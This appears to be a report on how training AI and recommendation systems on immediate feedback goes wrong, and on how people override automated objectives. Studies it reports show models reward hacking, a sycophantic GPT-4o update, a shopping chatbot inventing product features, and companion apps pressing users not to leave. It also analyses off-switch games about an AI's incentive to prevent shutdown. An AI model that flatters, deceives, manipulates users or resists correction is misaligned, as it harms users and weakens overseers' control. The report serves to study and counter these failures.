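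MONA also does not help when a single action does the damage. A misleading headline gets the click in one step, so the overseer has to recognise it as misleading. The system still benefits from making its current action look better to the overseer than it is. A model may also pursue a long-range aim that it picked up elsewhere in its training, even if MONA does not encourage that aim.

The experiments don't show how well the method works with a learned overseer. Heath (2026) tested this on the grid task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's published results, software with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of cases, while software trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the software also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

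This is weak evidence against MONA, because Heath trained the software for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. It is also weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because the software failed at nearly everything and so had little chance to cheat, as Heath acknowledges. The overseer had also learned what cheating looked like from examples, which a company worried about unknown strategies wouldn't have.

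Heath suggests content recommendation as a setting for future tests, since a system could shift people's preferences through many small steps that each look harmless. The hard part would be building an overseer that judges what is good for users and not just what engages them. If the overseer were trained to predict return visits, it would approve of a habit even when people wanted to break it.

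## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' immediate reactions?

Chatbot users can react to a reply as soon as they have read it, for example with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart. Developers can then train the chatbot to get more good reactions, much as a retailer can train its software to get more clicks. But people usually react before they find out whether the advice was good, and an easy way to please them is to agree with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's excessive agreement or flattery.

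### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

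OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented scores shows how an extra signal can do this. Someone asks whether to leave a job and put all their savings into a restaurant. One reply is candid and the other is flattering.

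| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The flattering reply gets the higher overall score once user ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though the main signal still scores the candid one higher. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The case is therefore suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on thumbs-up ratings.

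The update did well in most of OpenAI's tests before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. The measurements were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

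By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In its second, on 2 May, it disclosed the added reward signal and the testers' unease. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests look good, which would let human judgement override the test results. OpenAI planned to test for sycophancy before each release and let volunteers try some models early.

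Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* said OpenAI ignored its expert testers. OpenAI says it considered their doubts but gave more weight to users' positive reactions. Futurism was commenting on OpenAI's post, so its harsher description isn't independent evidence of what happened inside the company.

Kashmir Hill later wrote in the New York Times about people whom a chatbot's answers "sent" into a spiral, and her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. Individual cases can show that such harm is possible, but not how often the April version caused it. OpenAI withdrew that version within days, so nobody can tell from this episode whether users would have tired of the flattery or kept returning for it.

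### Rewarding hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from a similar attempt at Meta. The researchers trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to write replies that users would mark with a heart emoji. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart.

The researchers first trained a model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart, given the conversation so far. They used a million examples, with extra replies that had received hearts included to bring their share to 10%. They then used the model's prediction as a reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which the team had trained to earn hearts, predicted heart rates correlated strongly with actual ones (0.95).

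The live test compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

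Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

Not all of the extra hearts came from goodbyes. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some people may have enjoyed these conversations more. The paper's introduction describes a rise in hearts of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version that achieved this rise scored 16% lower on helpfulness and did worse on safety. Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a better balance.

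They chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. Users had 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14 if hearts made up 10 percentage points more of their first-day replies. But 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, and the aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 points. Even if giving more hearts made users stay, a rise of that size would increase the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

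Han and colleagues don't report whether retention changed in the live test. To limit the unwanted goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. This would discourage goodbyes in the middle of a conversation while still allowing them at the end.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

Another solution is to ask people for feedback once they know how the advice turned out. Real outcomes can take a long time, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated them in *RLHS*.

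In their main task, a shopper chooses among three products and has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. The shopper then buys one product or nothing, and the researchers calculate how well the decision served the shopper:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1.
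- Buying a product that does meet it scores the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid.

If a shopper pays $1,500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $1,000, the shopper scores 0.67 on what the researchers call true utility.

A larger language model played the shopper and judged which of two conversations was better. It judged one chatbot's conversations as soon as they ended, and the other's only after seeing the simulated result of the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. Each chatbot then had 10,000 of these comparisons to train on.

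The chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one set of tests with simulated shoppers, its average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71, so on average the shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot trained with hindsight was rated lower, at 0.41, but its average utility was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study in which 200 people used chatbots trained in the same two ways and rated them from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, rated the chatbot again, and chose whether to keep the product.

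| Feedback used in training | Rating straight away | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| With hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical. A developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Immediate feedback fails here because it depends on what the shopper expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. Lying about a television's resolution doesn't change the resolution in the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing from the lie when feedback is given with hindsight. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small model behind the chatbot simulated the outcomes instead of the larger model.

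The simulation does need to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in the estimated difference between two chatbots is at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the simulation covers 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error can't exceed about 0.05. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is about 60, too large to be a useful guarantee. A developer who gives more weight to the distant future therefore needs a much longer simulation.

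Shopping is also an unusually easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. It would be much harder to simulate the years after someone leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice, and to decide whether it turned out well. The training feedback also came from a language model. The human study tested the finished chatbots, so it doesn't show how well training would work with people's own feedback.

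### Scoring each reply or the whole sale

A sales conversation has a clear result, but only at the end. Developers can give a sales chatbot more frequent feedback by also scoring each reply, but a high-scoring reply may do little to bring about a sale. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a sales agent at Meituan, a Chinese services company.

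Each reply earned a reward for being close to a target length, or a penalty for repetition or copying from a script. The whole conversation earned a reward if the customer seemed ready to buy, minus penalties for breaking rules, for instance by making false promises.

Simply adding the two kinds of score can let one of them drown out the other. Suppose reply scores typically vary by 1 point and conversation scores by 10. Their sum typically varies by about √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10 points, so the quality of individual replies hardly affects it. The researchers therefore rescaled each kind of score separately before combining them:

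rescaled score = (score − average score) ÷ typical variation

Strictly, they applied this to how much better each result was than the system had predicted. Both kinds of score then had a similar influence on training.

| Training method | Conversion rate | Repetition between replies |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating past conversations | 22.23% | 35.87% |
| Best competing reward method | 22.88% | 15.29% |
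| Full new method | 24.44% | 2.71% |
| New method without separate rescaling | 24.13% | 1.68% |
| New method trained on single replies | 21.64% | 41.75% |

Training on single replies produced fewer conversions than imitating past conversations. Training on whole conversations seems to matter a great deal, because only then can the software learn how an early reply affects a later decision. Rescaling the reply scores and the final result separately, the paper's main idea, added only 0.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the problem this solves. Their formula implies that the final result overwhelms the reply scores, but they attribute the instability of competing methods in training to reply scores overwhelming the final result.

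The conversions were simulated. One language model played the customers, and another judged whether they intended to buy. Across 50 combinations of product and customer type, simulated conversion rates had a correlation of 0.97 with real ones. This is encouraging, but an agent could still learn to exploit a weakness in the simulated customers that real customers don't share, and only a live test could rule that out.

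Yang and colleagues call conversion a long-term goal, but their conversations last about ten turns. A discount factor of 1 gives every reply full credit for a sale at the end, but nothing after the conversation affects the reward, so a customer who cancels the next morning counts as much as one who stays for years. The paper also treats a lower "identity detection rate", apparently how often customers notice that the agent is software, as an improvement. Customers who find out later may trust the company less, but the reward wouldn't measure that effect.

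### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Training Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions made it too quick to say goodbye, but many companion apps try to stop users from leaving. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit from longer use.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular AI companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or refused to let them go.

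The share of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave none. The test doesn't show whether the companies designed these answers, trained their chatbots on engagement or used models that had learned such language elsewhere.

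The researchers then measured how well the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's answer to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
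| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands a reply | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five messages kept people longer. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In about 75% of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative message, they repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. A reward based on the number of messages would count a reply such as "You can't stop me" as a success.

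In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that lengthened conversations also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Coercive and needy messages had the strongest negative effects. The hint about one more thing, which kept people in the conversation longest, was less damaging, so an app that measured both time spent and departures might drop those messages but keep the hints.

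Losing a small share of users could cancel the gain. As a rough calculation, suppose people use an app for 20 minutes a day in one conversation. The hint adds 82 seconds, so total use rises unless more than about 6% of users leave because of it. But the researchers found a goodbye in only 12% to 23% of earlier conversations with three chatbots. At 12%, the average gain falls to 10 seconds a day, and losing 0.8% of users would cancel it. These figures also assume that the hint works as well on the hundredth day as on the first, which seems unlikely.

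The experiments measured people's intentions to leave after a single conversation with an unfamiliar companion, not whether they left. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might find it harder to leave.

### Flattery that makes people want to return

People can often recognise a companion chatbot's plea not to leave as manipulation, but flattery is harder to spot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that people liked a chatbot more when it took their side, and were more willing to use it again.

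The researchers first measured how common such flattery is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had decided the writer was. On average, 11 language models told the writer they weren't at fault in 51% of these cases.

They then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a chatbot's verdict on it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version that defended their behaviour or one that criticised it. Compared with people who had talked to the critical version, those who had talked to the flattering one:

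- felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship
- rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher
- trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more
- were 13% more likely to say that they would use it for similar questions again

The first experiment also found a 13% difference in willingness to return. But both experiments compared flattery with open criticism. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from people disliking a harsh chatbot, and a tactful one that raised the other person's point of view might have done better. Participants said how willing they were to return right after the conversation ended, and nobody checked whether they did.

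Even so, the result suggests that retention may not reveal this kind of harm. A shopper who buys the wrong television finds out when it arrives, but someone wrongly told they were right in a quarrel may lose a friend and blame the friend. Participants described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as they did the critical one, so they had little reason to suspect its advice was biased. If they go back, the developer will see a loyal user, whether they return out of satisfaction or habit.

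Flattery raised both trust and the intention to return in these experiments, which is a problem for plans to replace immediate ratings with longer-term ones. Han and colleagues, for example, suggest retention and trust as signals for future training. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction has the same weakness if it means asking people whether they are satisfied, because someone who never discovers that the advice was bad may remain satisfied for years.

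A developer can instead measure sycophancy without asking the user, by testing how often a model sides with people most others think are in the wrong, as Cheng and colleagues did with the Reddit posts. The crowd's verdict isn't always right, and on Reddit it probably reflects American norms. But a chatbot can't improve its score on this test by flattering the user.

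## How do people correct or override an automated objective?

People can override an automated system when they define its score, limit what it may do, decide whether to launch a change, or intervene once it is running. Early decisions cover many cases at once, but people who intervene later can use what they know about the particular case.

### Putting a price on future harm

Amazon once scored its email team in a way that rewarded sending too many emails, according to Ronny Kohavi, whose department included the team, in Lenny's Podcast's *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023). The team got credit for every purchase a customer made after arriving from one of its recommendation emails. Nothing counted against sending more, so the team raised its score by sending more emails, which resulted in what Kohavi calls spam.

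Amazon considered limiting how often it could email each customer, but chose to model the cost of annoying people instead. Its analysts estimated how much future value Amazon lost when someone unsubscribed, and arrived at a few dollars. The new score was, in effect:

score = revenue from the campaign − price per lost subscriber × subscribers lost

With this charge included, more than half of the campaigns Amazon was sending had a negative score. Kohavi was recalling events from about twenty years earlier and gave no figures for the change in total profit.

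Suppose a campaign earns $3,000 and loses 200 subscribers. At a price of $10 per lost subscriber, it has a net gain of $1,000. At $15 it breaks even, and at $20 it has a net loss of $1,000. Whether to run the campaign therefore depends on the price assigned to a lost subscriber.

To set the price, someone has to estimate what a subscriber is worth, and that depends on how the firm will treat the subscribers it keeps. In the earlier email example, a subscriber was worth $25 to a shop that sent one email a week and $12 to a shop that sent three. At $25 this campaign loses $2,000, but at $12 it gains $600. A shop that already sends too many emails will therefore put a low price on losing subscribers, and sending even more will look profitable. It can avoid this by estimating what a subscriber would be worth if it sent fewer emails.

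A price on harm is easy to apply, because software can include it in every decision once someone sets it. The main costs are the analysis and the immediate sales lost from campaigns the firm no longer sends. But the price covers only the harm the firm counts. Amazon's charge applied when people unsubscribed, but not when they stayed on the list and stopped reading.

The charge also led Amazon to change its unsubscribe page. By default, someone who unsubscribed from an email about an author's new book would now stop getting emails about authors but keep getting other kinds. Amazon lost less with each unsubscribe, learned which kinds of email people disliked, and could send more of the others. But a customer who wanted no emails might have to unsubscribe more than once, and the score wouldn't include that annoyance.

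### Setting limits

A firm that can't agree on a penalty for each message can set a limit instead, such as a frequency cap, which restricts how many messages each person gets. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a general version of the problem, in which software chooses the most valuable messages within a cap for each user, a cap for each channel (such as email), a minimum and maximum for each campaign, and a shared budget.

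A cap also implies a price. Let vᵢ be the value of message i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the firm sends it and 0 if not. The firm wants the highest total of vᵢyᵢ while sending no more than C messages. A standard method is to drop the cap and charge λ for each message above it:

Σ vᵢyᵢ − λ(Σ yᵢ − C) = Σ (vᵢ − λ)yᵢ + λC

The last term doesn't depend on which messages the firm sends, so the best choice is to send every message worth more than λ. If someone picks λ so that exactly C messages qualify, the charge and the cap produce the same decisions. λ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and here it is the value of a person's attention implied by the cap. If the cap is too high to stop any worthwhile message, λ is zero.

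Suppose a shop could send Maria five emails this week, worth 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1 cents, and Tom three, worth 3, 2 and 1 cents. It could limit itself to two emails per person or four in total.

| Rule | Maria's emails | Tom's emails | Total value | Implied price per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two per person | 9, 6 | 3, 2 | 20 cents | 4 to 6 cents for Maria, 1 to 2 for Tom |
| Four in total | 9, 6, 4 | 3 | 22 cents | 2 to 3 cents for both |

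A cap per person puts a higher price on Maria's attention, because more senders want it. A limit on the total sets one price for everyone and earns more, but Maria gets an extra email. *Reinforcement Learning-based Product Delivery Frequency Control* (2020) draws this distinction between capping each user's messages and limiting a system's total volume. In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022), the software must keep total notifications below one limit and expected clicks above another. The solution is a single rule for all users:

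send if extra visits + a × chance of a click > b

Here b is the penalty the volume limit puts on each notification, and a is the value the click target puts on each expected click.

LinkedIn has used both penalties and limits to decide which marketing emails to send. According to *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (2024), it used to rank emails by predicted conversions minus a fixed multiple of predicted unsubscriptions, then send each member the highest-ranked ones, up to a cap. It replaced this ranking with an optimisation under explicit limits, including a maximum number of unsubscriptions and minimum numbers of emails for business products and for consumer products. Those minimums could force LinkedIn to interrupt members with emails it would otherwise drop.

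If every email becomes twice as valuable in December, a fixed penalty per email lets more of them through, while a cap holds the number steady. The penalty implied by the cap therefore doubles, although people's attention may be worth no more to them than in November. This makes a cap safer if harm rises sharply after, say, the third email in a week, but a fixed penalty is better if each email does about the same harm and some are very valuable.

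Guardrail metrics can imply contradictory values for a subscriber. Suppose a shop rejects any campaign that loses more than 150 subscribers. It turns down a campaign that earns $3,000 and loses 200, which makes sense only if a subscriber is worth at least $15. It then accepts one that earns $500 and loses 140, which makes sense only if a subscriber is worth less than about $3.60. If the shop instead limited losses to 200 subscribers across all campaigns, it could choose the first campaign and earn six times as much while losing 60 more subscribers.

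People who set a limit need to know how much harm they can tolerate, but they don't need to put a value on each unit of harm. The limit works immediately, but the value of any good messages it blocks is lost. Kohavi describes a limit at Bing, where the advertising team gets a fixed average number of vertical pixels per search. The team can show no ads on one results page and three on another, and it can launch any change that earns more from the same space.

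However, a limit on volume still leaves an incentive to increase immediate response in ways the limit doesn't cover. An email system limited to two messages a week may send the two with the most misleading subject lines. An ads team with a pixel budget could fill the same space with ads that get more clicks and disappoint more people.

### Stopping a launch

A manager can also refuse to launch a change that has passed its tests. Firms automate the simplest refusals. Kohavi (2012) recommends starting an experiment on 0.1% of users, checking for serious problems and then increasing the share in steps. A small group is enough to reveal large effects because the number of users needed falls with the square of the effect, so detecting a 10% difference takes one ten-thousandth as many people as detecting a 0.1% difference. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues,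 2020) reports that critical measurements are often available within minutes, so a firm can stop a very bad experiment almost at once.

An automatic stop works only if the harm worsens a metric. In one Bing experiment, a bug made the search results very poor, yet the number of distinct searches rose by over 10% and revenue by over 30%. The bad results made people search more and made the ads look more relevant. A rule of launching any change that raised searches and revenue would have led to the bug being launched.

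A suspiciously good result can also be real. When a Bing engineer moved the second line of each ad into its title, revenue rose by about 12% and set off an alarm. Kohavi's colleagues looked for a bug and repeated the experiment several times, but found nothing wrong and no significant harm to users. The change was worth about $100 million a year. No one could tell from the revenue figures alone which of these two results was a mistake, so someone had to look at what users were getting.

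Such a check can reveal a missing measurement, as it did when Microsoft tested a new search index for Windows. The index gave more relevant results but used so much processing power that it drained laptop batteries. Kohavi says the team recorded the problem so that the next version would take battery life into account.

A person deciding on a launch therefore needs the test results and some knowledge of what they leave out. OpenAI's expert testers had such knowledge when they felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update. The decision usually takes as long as the test, often weeks, but it can keep a harmful change from reaching most users. However, people also block good ideas. When Greg Linden proposed recommending products to Amazon customers based on the contents of their shopping carts, a senior person wanted to stop the project because the suggestions might distract people from paying. A test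 went ahead anyway and was, in Kohavi's words, "wildly successful".

### Stepping in after launch

Once a system is running, a person can replace one of its decisions. Around 2003, software chose the offers on Amazon's home page by measuring in real time how much each one earned. It kept putting a credit card offer at the top, which looked wrong because hardly anyone clicked on it. Kohavi's team found that the software had ranked the offer correctly because the few people who took the card were very profitable. The team moved the offer to the shopping cart, where people were about to pay, and added a simple calculation. Kohavi says this worked well for both Amazon and its customers. The software could not have found this solution because it could only rank offers for the home page.

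Overriding individual decisions takes effect immediately but requires a lot of staff time. If a shop sends 100,000 emails a week and someone spends 30 seconds checking each one, that takes about 830 hours, or 21 full-time employees. Checking only the 500 emails to people who have recently complained or cancelled an order takes about four hours. The smaller check could still catch the Mother's Day offer to the bereaved customer, as long as whoever took her cancellation recorded the reason.

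A firm can also suspend the whole system. Whoever does this must know that the system is doing harm, but not what it should do instead. The firm loses every good decision the system would have made while it was off. It also needs a replacement, such as an older version or a fixed rule. Groupon had no such fallback when it cut its messages.

### Why the same choice comes back

Cancelling a campaign doesn't change how the software scores the next one. Suppose the software counts only revenue, and a manager cancels a campaign that would earn $3,000 and lose 200 subscribers. The software might then propose one that would earn $2,900 and lose 190. The manager can cancel that one too, but will face a similar choice next week. If the manager instead changes the score to subtract $20 for each lost subscriber, the first campaign scores −$1,000 and the second −$900, and the software proposes neither.

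Logging a cancelled email as unopened can also mislead the software, which may learn that people dislike the product the email advertised. If the log omits the email, the software learns nothing from the cancellation. MONA, the method described earlier, instead includes an overseer's approval of each step in the training score, so that approval affects later choices.

A firm can use its corrections to work out what the score should have been. If a manager rejects a campaign that earns $3,000 and loses 200 subscribers, the decision implies that each subscriber is worth more than $15. If the manager then accepts one that earns $3,000 and loses 120, the implied value is less than $25. A few more decisions would narrow the range. But this works only if the manager is consistent and considers only revenue and lost subscribers. If the manager actually rejected the first campaign because of a tasteless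 photograph, the software would learn the wrong value and might use the photograph again.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies similar reasoning to the reward function, treating the written reward as evidence about the true reward the designer had in mind. Most software instead treats the written reward as a complete statement of what the designer wants. The designer chose it because it led to good behaviour in the situations they were considering, so it may provide little information about what they want in other situations.

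The system starts with a set of possible true rewards and a prior probability for each. It then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

probability of a true reward, given the written one ∝ prior probability × chance that a designer with that goal would have written this reward for those situations

In the earlier news app example, the designer wrote a reward for clicks when editors produced only dull or informative headlines. The designer may have chosen this reward because they wanted clicks for their own sake, or because they wanted loyal readers and had noticed that informative headlines got more clicks. The table shows how much each headline is worth under each goal, in invented points.

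| Headline | If the goal is clicks | If the goal is loyal readers | Average, if the goals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Informative | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Misleading | 6 | −10 | −2 |

The two goals agree on the first two headlines, so you can't tell from the written reward which goal the designer had. Ordinary software would switch to misleading headlines as soon as it could write them, but software that averages over both goals chooses the informative headline.

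This result depends on the prior. If the software had started with a 90% probability that the goal was clicks, the misleading headline would average 4.4 points and win. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also suggest that the system avoid situations where its reward estimate is very uncertain. The misleading headline could be worth anything from −10 to 6, so a system that follows this rule would still reject it.

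*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes the written reward leads to nearly the best behaviour in the original situations. That assumption is doubtful for a firm that has always judged its emails by one week's sales, because its reward was already short-sighted in ordinary use. The software would infer a short-sighted goal. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward close to the true one. If no reward in the prior gives weight to a customer's bereavement, the software can't infer that the bereavement matters.

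A system that is too cautious might avoid a useful new kind of headline because it is unfamiliar. More evidence from the designer can help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that lets designers write a separate reward for each situation and treats all of them as evidence about one underlying goal. The paper reports that this reduced the burden on designers and led to better performance. A shop could write one score for new subscribers, one for regular customers and one for the Christmas season, instead of working out a single formula for all three.

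### When a system has a reason to accept correction

Software that ranks emails usually can't stop anyone from switching it off. Researchers have studied what would happen if a more capable system could. A system that is certain of its objective has an incentive to prevent a shutdown, because it can't receive more reward once it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out its three options. The robot can act, which gives an uncertain utility u. It can switch itself off, which gives 0. Or it can let the person decide. A person who knows u and makes no mistakes allows the action when u is positive and switches the robot off when u is negative. The expected results are:

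- act: average of u
- switch off: 0
- let the person decide: average of (u if positive, otherwise 0)

Letting the person decide is never worse than the other two options, and is better when u could be positive or negative. If the person presses the switch, the robot treats that as evidence that the action would have done harm.

Suppose a system can run a campaign worth 10 points if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The table compares running it immediately with asking a manager first.

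| Chance that the campaign is good | Act without asking | Ask a manager who is always right | Ask a manager who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A system that is 60% sure a campaign is good gains from asking either manager. One that is 95% sure gains a little from asking the manager who is always right, but would do better to ignore the manager who makes mistakes. With these payoffs, a system that thinks a campaign is probably good should ask only if the manager is less likely to be wrong than it is.

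*The Off-Switch Game* therefore concludes that the robot has a positive incentive to keep its switch working only if the person is "not too irrational". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that a robot facing a fully rational person never disables the switch, but that if the person can make mistakes, the robot leaves it working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, as the 95% row shows. And since a system usually becomes more certain as it learns, its reason to accept correction may weaken, even if what it has learned is wrong.

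The mathematics also assumes that the robot is built to serve the person's preferences and accounts for the chance that it has misunderstood them. Software trained to maximise clicks has no uncertainty about whether clicks are good, so it doesn't treat being switched off as evidence of a mistake. Designers would have to build in that uncertainty and keep the system from being too confident in its prior. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its model covers only a single exchange between the robot and the person, and assumes that they share a known prior, which is unlikely in practice.

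*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements for such a system: people can safely turn it off, it neither blocks a shutdown nor causes one, and it pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time. A system that asked about every email would meet the first two, but the shop would again need 21 people to answer its questions. If each answer takes manager time worth 1 point, the system in the table should ask when it is 60% sure but not when it is 95% sure, even if the manager is always right.

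The game also includes only one person, whereas a shop has an owner, a manager and thousands of subscribers. If the system defers to a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales, the manager may approve a campaign that the owner and most of the subscribers would have stopped.

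## Do human overrides improve the results?

Researchers have tested human overrides mainly in retail, where managers can change the stock decisions, sales forecasts and prices that software has calculated. Some overrides raised profit and others lowered it.

### Stocking car parts

Two field experiments with car parts gave opposite results. In the first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), software recommended which products a retailer should remove from which shops. For each product, the retailer followed the software in about 15% of the shops, chosen at random. In the rest, merchants, the staff who decide what each shop stocks, could overrule the software and keep the product. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

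But overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing, and lowered it on mature and declining ones. A merchant who knows that a recent car model is selling well may have information that the software lacks, because new parts have a short sales history. Older parts have years of sales records, so the merchant has less to add. The average loss is less certain than this difference between products. In several alternative calculations, the loss was significant only at the 10% level, while the difference was clear in all of them.

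In the second experiment, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*) let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the sales forecast that went into the stocking software. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation.

Merchants in the first experiment overrode the software's final decisions, while those in the second changed its inputs. For example, a merchant who hears that a repair chain is opening next to a shop might raise the forecast for brake discs from 10 a month to 20. The software can then calculate how many to stock, given delivery times and storage costs. A merchant who overrides the final decision has to do that calculation too. This may explain the opposite results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The first, for instance, covered only products the software had proposed removing. The second covered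 17,476 products but only 24 merchants, according to Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, so a few unusually good merchants could have raised the average.

Kesavan and colleagues also found that a more accurate forecast does not necessarily bring more profit. Suppose customers want 20 brake discs, the software forecasts 17 and a merchant changes this to 24. The software is off by 3 and the merchant by 4. If the shop loses €10 on each missed sale and pays €1 to store each leftover disc, stocking 17 discs costs it €30 in missed sales, while stocking 24 costs it €4 in storage.

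### Changing sales forecasts

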